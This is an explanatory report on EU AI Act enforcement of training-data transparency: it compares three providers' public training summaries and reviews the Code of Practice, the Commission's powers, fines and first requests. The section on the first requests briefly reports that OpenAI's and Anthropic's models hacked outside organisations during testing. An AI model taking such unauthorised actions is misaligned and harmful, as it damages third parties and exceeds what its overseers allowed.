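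All of these are researchers' judgements and have no legal force. A summary graded C might satisfy the Act, and one graded B might break it by omitting a single mandatory item.

### Three summaries compared

The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 with the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers version 1.5 of Apertus.

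| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text data | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | 18 datasets |
| Scraped domains | Kinds of site only | Kinds of site only | No details |
| User data | From ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | Feedback, and chats that users agree to share | None |
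| Models behind synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Types of model only | No details |
| Grades in December 2026 (transparency, usefulness) | C+, D+ | C, D+ | B+, A+ |

A newspaper publisher would learn very little from the two commercial summaries, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names any domain it scraped. OpenAI describes its main scraped sources in categories such as technical repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. Anthropic mentions reference sites and maths sites, and says the domains include some ending in .com, .org and .net.

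They might defend this by pointing to the explanatory notice, where the Commission refers to a summary of the top domains in "summarised narrative form". But the template itself calls for a list of the top 10 per cent and suggests a downloadable file, which would make no sense for a paragraph of prose. The AI Accountability Lab treats the missing list as a serious fault. Its *GPT-5.5* (2026), which evaluates an earlier OpenAI summary with the same omission, scores the section on scraped data at only 24 per cent for usefulness.

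Some answers are also confusing. OpenAI ticks "no" for training on users' interactions with the model but "yes" for training on their interactions with its other products, which it lists as ChatGPT and Codex. Someone who read only the first answer would conclude that OpenAI does not train on chats.

The commercial summaries contain some useful information. Anthropic discloses that part of its data came from physical texts it acquired, and OpenAI discloses that it crawled material dating from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI also reports taking steps to apply current robots.txt opt-outs to public web datasets compiled by other organisations, which the Code's commitment on opt-outs does not cover.

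The Swiss institute went much further on public datasets. It links to them, gives their licences and describes how it filtered them. If a website had opted out by January 2025, the institute removed that site's pages from all earlier crawls, back to 2013. It has published much of the code that prepares the data and promises the rest. A publisher with some technical skill could search the datasets for its own articles.

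Even so, the Apertus summary is incomplete. The institute ticks "yes" for using crawlers and for creating synthetic data, but does not name the crawlers or the models it used. An earlier evaluation, AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5*, criticised the missing crawler details and gave the summary a C and a C+, well below its grades in December.

### How much detail is enough?

Some critics consider the template too vague even when a provider completes it in full. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* notes that the Commission adopted the think tank's proposed data categories but replaced exact sizes with broad ranges. For rightholders, the larger problem is that a list of domains does not identify works. A newspaper that finds its domain on the list can tell that the provider scraped its site, but not which articles it took. A novelist whose book circulates in a dataset under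 someone else's name cannot tell from the list whether it was used.

The Commission replies that an inventory of works would go beyond a "summary". Recital 107 supports this reading, since its examples are a list of the main data collections and a narrative account of the rest. The European Parliament's proposal for an itemised list would therefore need new legislation. But the template leaves many rightholders without the evidence they need to enforce their rights. The Commission refers them to mediation and to the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property, under which a court can order a company to disclose information. Such an order requires an infringement case, however, and Like Company's dispute with Google shows how hard it is to bring one without knowing what was in the training data.

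The summaries are also hard to verify. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether a particular work was in the data. Outside researchers cannot check this unless the provider publishes its datasets. The AI Accountability Lab marked GPT-5.5 down on correctness for faults such as imprecise dates. Unlike outsiders, the AI Office can demand the confidential technical documentation and compare its account of the training data with the public summary. That could expose a false statement about sources, though probably not the use of one author's book.

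A list of sources also does not show how a developer selected material from them. Two companies could both name Common Crawl, even if one kept mostly English technical pages and the other favoured news in many languages. Their summaries might look much the same, although their models were trained on very different material. This makes the template less useful to researchers who study bias and to businesses that want to know whether a model will serve their customers well.

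The Commission deliberately left the data mixture and selection methods out of the summary to protect trade secrets. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) describes training data as among the industry's most closely guarded secrets. A competitor that knew the exact mixture and methods could avoid expensive experiments.

It is much less clear that a list of domains would reveal anything valuable. Open Future argues that the major developers all train on roughly the same public material, so their lists would be nearly identical and reveal no secrets. Nobody can test this until several developers publish their lists. If Open Future is right, researchers would also learn little from the lists about why models differ, though a publisher could still check whether its own site is listed.

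If Open Future is wrong and the lists differ, companies have a commercial reason to keep them private. But the Commission considered trade secrets when it wrote the template, and decided that providers should name their top domains and could keep their training recipe private. A provider that also withholds the domains is replacing the Commission's judgment with its own.

The burden on providers is a weaker objection. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to manage the task. Small teams have managed it, although a team that trains on a few public datasets has less to record than a company with its own crawler, licensing deals and millions of users. However, a company can generate the domain list from its crawler's records.

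Better tools could make the summaries easier to write and find. The Commission planned to offer the template as an online form. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest building the form into a central portal that would hold every summary, because finding the documents took them a lot of effort. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5, for example, was linked only from a help page.

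## How compliance is shown and how the Commission enforces it

A provider must also be able to show that its documentation and copyright policy satisfy the law. Under Article 53(4), it can do this by following a code of practice, complying with a European harmonised standard, or demonstrating "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Of the ways to show compliance, only this one creates a presumption of conformity. The Commission must assume that a provider following the standard meets the duties it covers, unless the Commission can show otherwise. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose AI models, so providers choose between the Code of Practice and their own methods.

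### What signing the Code brings

On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have if they showed compliance in other ways. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce for signatories that works on applying the Code consistently.

Signing the code of practice does not create a presumption of conformity, and the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. Signing also does not guarantee a complete training summary. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, but their summaries leave out the domains they scraped.

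The main practical benefit of signing the Code is better treatment by the Commission. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and must supply more detail. The guidelines also suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the Code, so a company that rejects the Code may still have to use it as a benchmark.

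*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories of the Code of Practice were expected to face smaller fines. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but it does not guarantee a reduction.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter so, like Meta, it must show by other means that it meets Article 53's transparency and copyright duties.

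Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI objected that the copyright chapter overreached and that other parts of the Code would harm innovation. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

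Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis in the copyright chapter, because Article 53 does not mention the contact point for complaints or the safeguards against infringing outputs. The Commission answers that the Code is voluntary, so a company that dislikes these measures can leave them out and defend its own policy. Meta's complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company outside the Code knows even less about what the Commission will accept.

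The accusation of coercion is partly fair, since extra scrutiny does put pressure on companies to sign the code of practice. But the Commission also has a practical reason to ask more of providers that haven't signed, because they haven't already told it which measures they will take.

### From informal talks to withdrawal

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so a provider does not have to deal with 27 national regulators over Article 53.

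Enforcement normally starts with informal talks. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission FAQ about the most advanced models, calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Commission's first tool of choice. The Commission may use its formal powers when these talks are not enough.

The Commission's first formal power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, along with anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. This is probably the most useful power for enforcing Article 53, because the Commission could ask a provider for the crawler records behind its training summary.

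If the provider's answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets the procedure and allows the Commission to demand access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators can get every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluators.

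These evaluations suit safety questions better than copyright ones. An evaluator could test whether a model reproduces a newspaper's articles, but a model that fails to reproduce an article may still have been trained on it. The weights do not contain a list of sources to check.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk or, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a training summary is missing, the obvious measure would be to require the provider to publish one. Article 93 also says that if a provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this part of the article to competition law.

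In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A vague copyright policy is unlikely to justify such action.

### How large a fine can be

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to comply with a request for information, ignores a corrective measure or refuses access for an evaluation. The ceiling is the same in each case:

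maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

The maximum fine is €15 million for a company whose turnover in the preceding financial year was €500 million or less, and 3 per cent of that turnover for a larger company. At a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The fixed amount weighs more heavily on small developers. A company with an annual turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined three times that amount, because Article 101 sets no lower maximum for small firms. But the article requires fines to be proportionate, so a small developer that published its summary a few weeks late should expect a much smaller fine.

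Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years to act. If an infringement is continuing, the five years start only when it ends, so a provider cannot escape a fine simply by leaving its summary unpublished for that long. Each request for information also restarts the period, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

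### Can the Commission fine a company for ignoring a first request?

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may leave a "simple" request unanswered, and it risks a fine only if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. To compel an answer, the Commission must adopt a formal decision.

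Accounts differ on whether the AI Act works the same way. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says that a company that does not reply to a request gets a second one and risks a fine only if it ignores that too. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that failing to comply with a request may itself lead to a fine.

The Act supports the law firm's view. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a first request for information, provided that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Article 91 provides for only one kind of request and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with such a request, without requiring a second one. The procedural regulation of July 2026 has no separate rule for simple requests either.

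The company would still have a reasonable defence. Article 91 requires the request to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not the fine for not answering. A company that received a "simple" request without a warning about that fine could argue that it did not know it had to answer. A second, explicit request would remove that argument, so the two steps are a sensible precaution even though the Act does not require them.

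Under Article 101, a provider that fails to answer a request or refuses access can be fined up to the full 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for these failures, of 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, which Article 101 does not contain.

### The first requests

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during testing. Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to both companies about the incidents.

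The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them to Euractiv. The requests fell into two groups with different legal bases.

More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, a matter covered by Article 53. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. By that account, a provider that had published an incomplete form and answered the questions might not have received a request.

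The Commission sent the other group of questions to some developers of the most advanced models, asking about their duties under Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

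On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies. A Commission spokesman said only that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, a report from the news agency AFP published in The Star, does not name the companies and describes the requests as a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

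Since then, the news has mostly been about safety. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

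The Commission may soon open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 December, The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that this could happen that month or in January. The Commission said that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Some lawyers doubt that it can act over the incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research.

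That dispute does not affect the copyright requests, which concern models already on the market. The Act keeps the companies' replies confidential, so outsiders will mostly have to judge the requests by whether the companies publish the missing summaries. The AI Accountability Lab counted dozens still missing in early December.

Four months is also a short time in EU enforcement. Christoph notes that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

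The Commission faces political pressure both to enforce the Act firmly and to hold back. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law.

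### Can the AI Office check what it receives?

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, according to figures a Commission official gave Soares. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. Soares reports that a proposal to add 38 more posts to the office depended on the EU's 2027 budget, though Fortune (2026) reported that the office was already expanding by that number.

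If the compliance team handled the copyright requests alone, it would have about one person for each company. The AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the size of the two teams combined.

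Whether the AI Office has enough staff depends on how deeply it wants to check. Finding out whether a company has published a summary takes minutes. Checking the summary against the template takes longer, but the AI Accountability Lab has already done this for dozens of summaries, so the AI Office can do at least as much without a large team.

Checking whether the answers are true is much harder. The office would have to compare a summary with crawler logs and training datasets that only the provider holds, and it would need engineers who could tell whether the provider had handed over everything. In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, three organisations, including Pour Demain, warn that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about training compute. Those figures also matter to Article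 53, because they are needed to apply the compute thresholds.

The Commission has outside help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent AI experts and a lead scientific adviser, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, specialises in the safety and verification of AI systems. The panel and Abate are better placed to help with model evaluations than with copyright policies.

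Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged firm enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This would leave most smaller providers largely unchecked, even though Article 53 applies to them too. It might do little harm to the oversight of training summaries, since the largest companies have published some of the least detailed ones. The bigger risk is that safety cases take up all the time the office has for those companies.

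### Who can complain

Complaints could help the AI Office, which is small, decide what to investigate. The Act gives downstream providers the clearest right to complain, and they can report a model's provider to the Office through a dedicated channel. For example, a company building a hiring tool might ask its model supplier where the training data came from and receive one vague sentence. The company can then complain that the supplier has breached Article 53, setting out the facts and the provisions concerned.

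The Commission does not have to open proceedings. If it opens them because of such a complaint and later wants to close them without a decision on a fine, it must first let the complainant give its views. Some companies may hesitate to complain about a supplier their product depends on.

Members of the public have no dedicated channel for reporting an alleged breach of Article 53 unless they also build products on the model. The AI Office's Complaint Tool is open to any person or organisation, but it covers alleged infringements by providers of AI systems that the office supervises, whereas Article 53 concerns models. A newspaper that wants to report a missing domain list can still write to the AI Office, or complain to the provider through the contact point that the Code requires of signatories, but neither step obliges the Commission to respond.

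The AI Office has also opened a confidential Whistleblower Tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or models. For example, an engineer who helped assemble a training dataset may know that the published summary is false, which the office would struggle to discover from documents alone.
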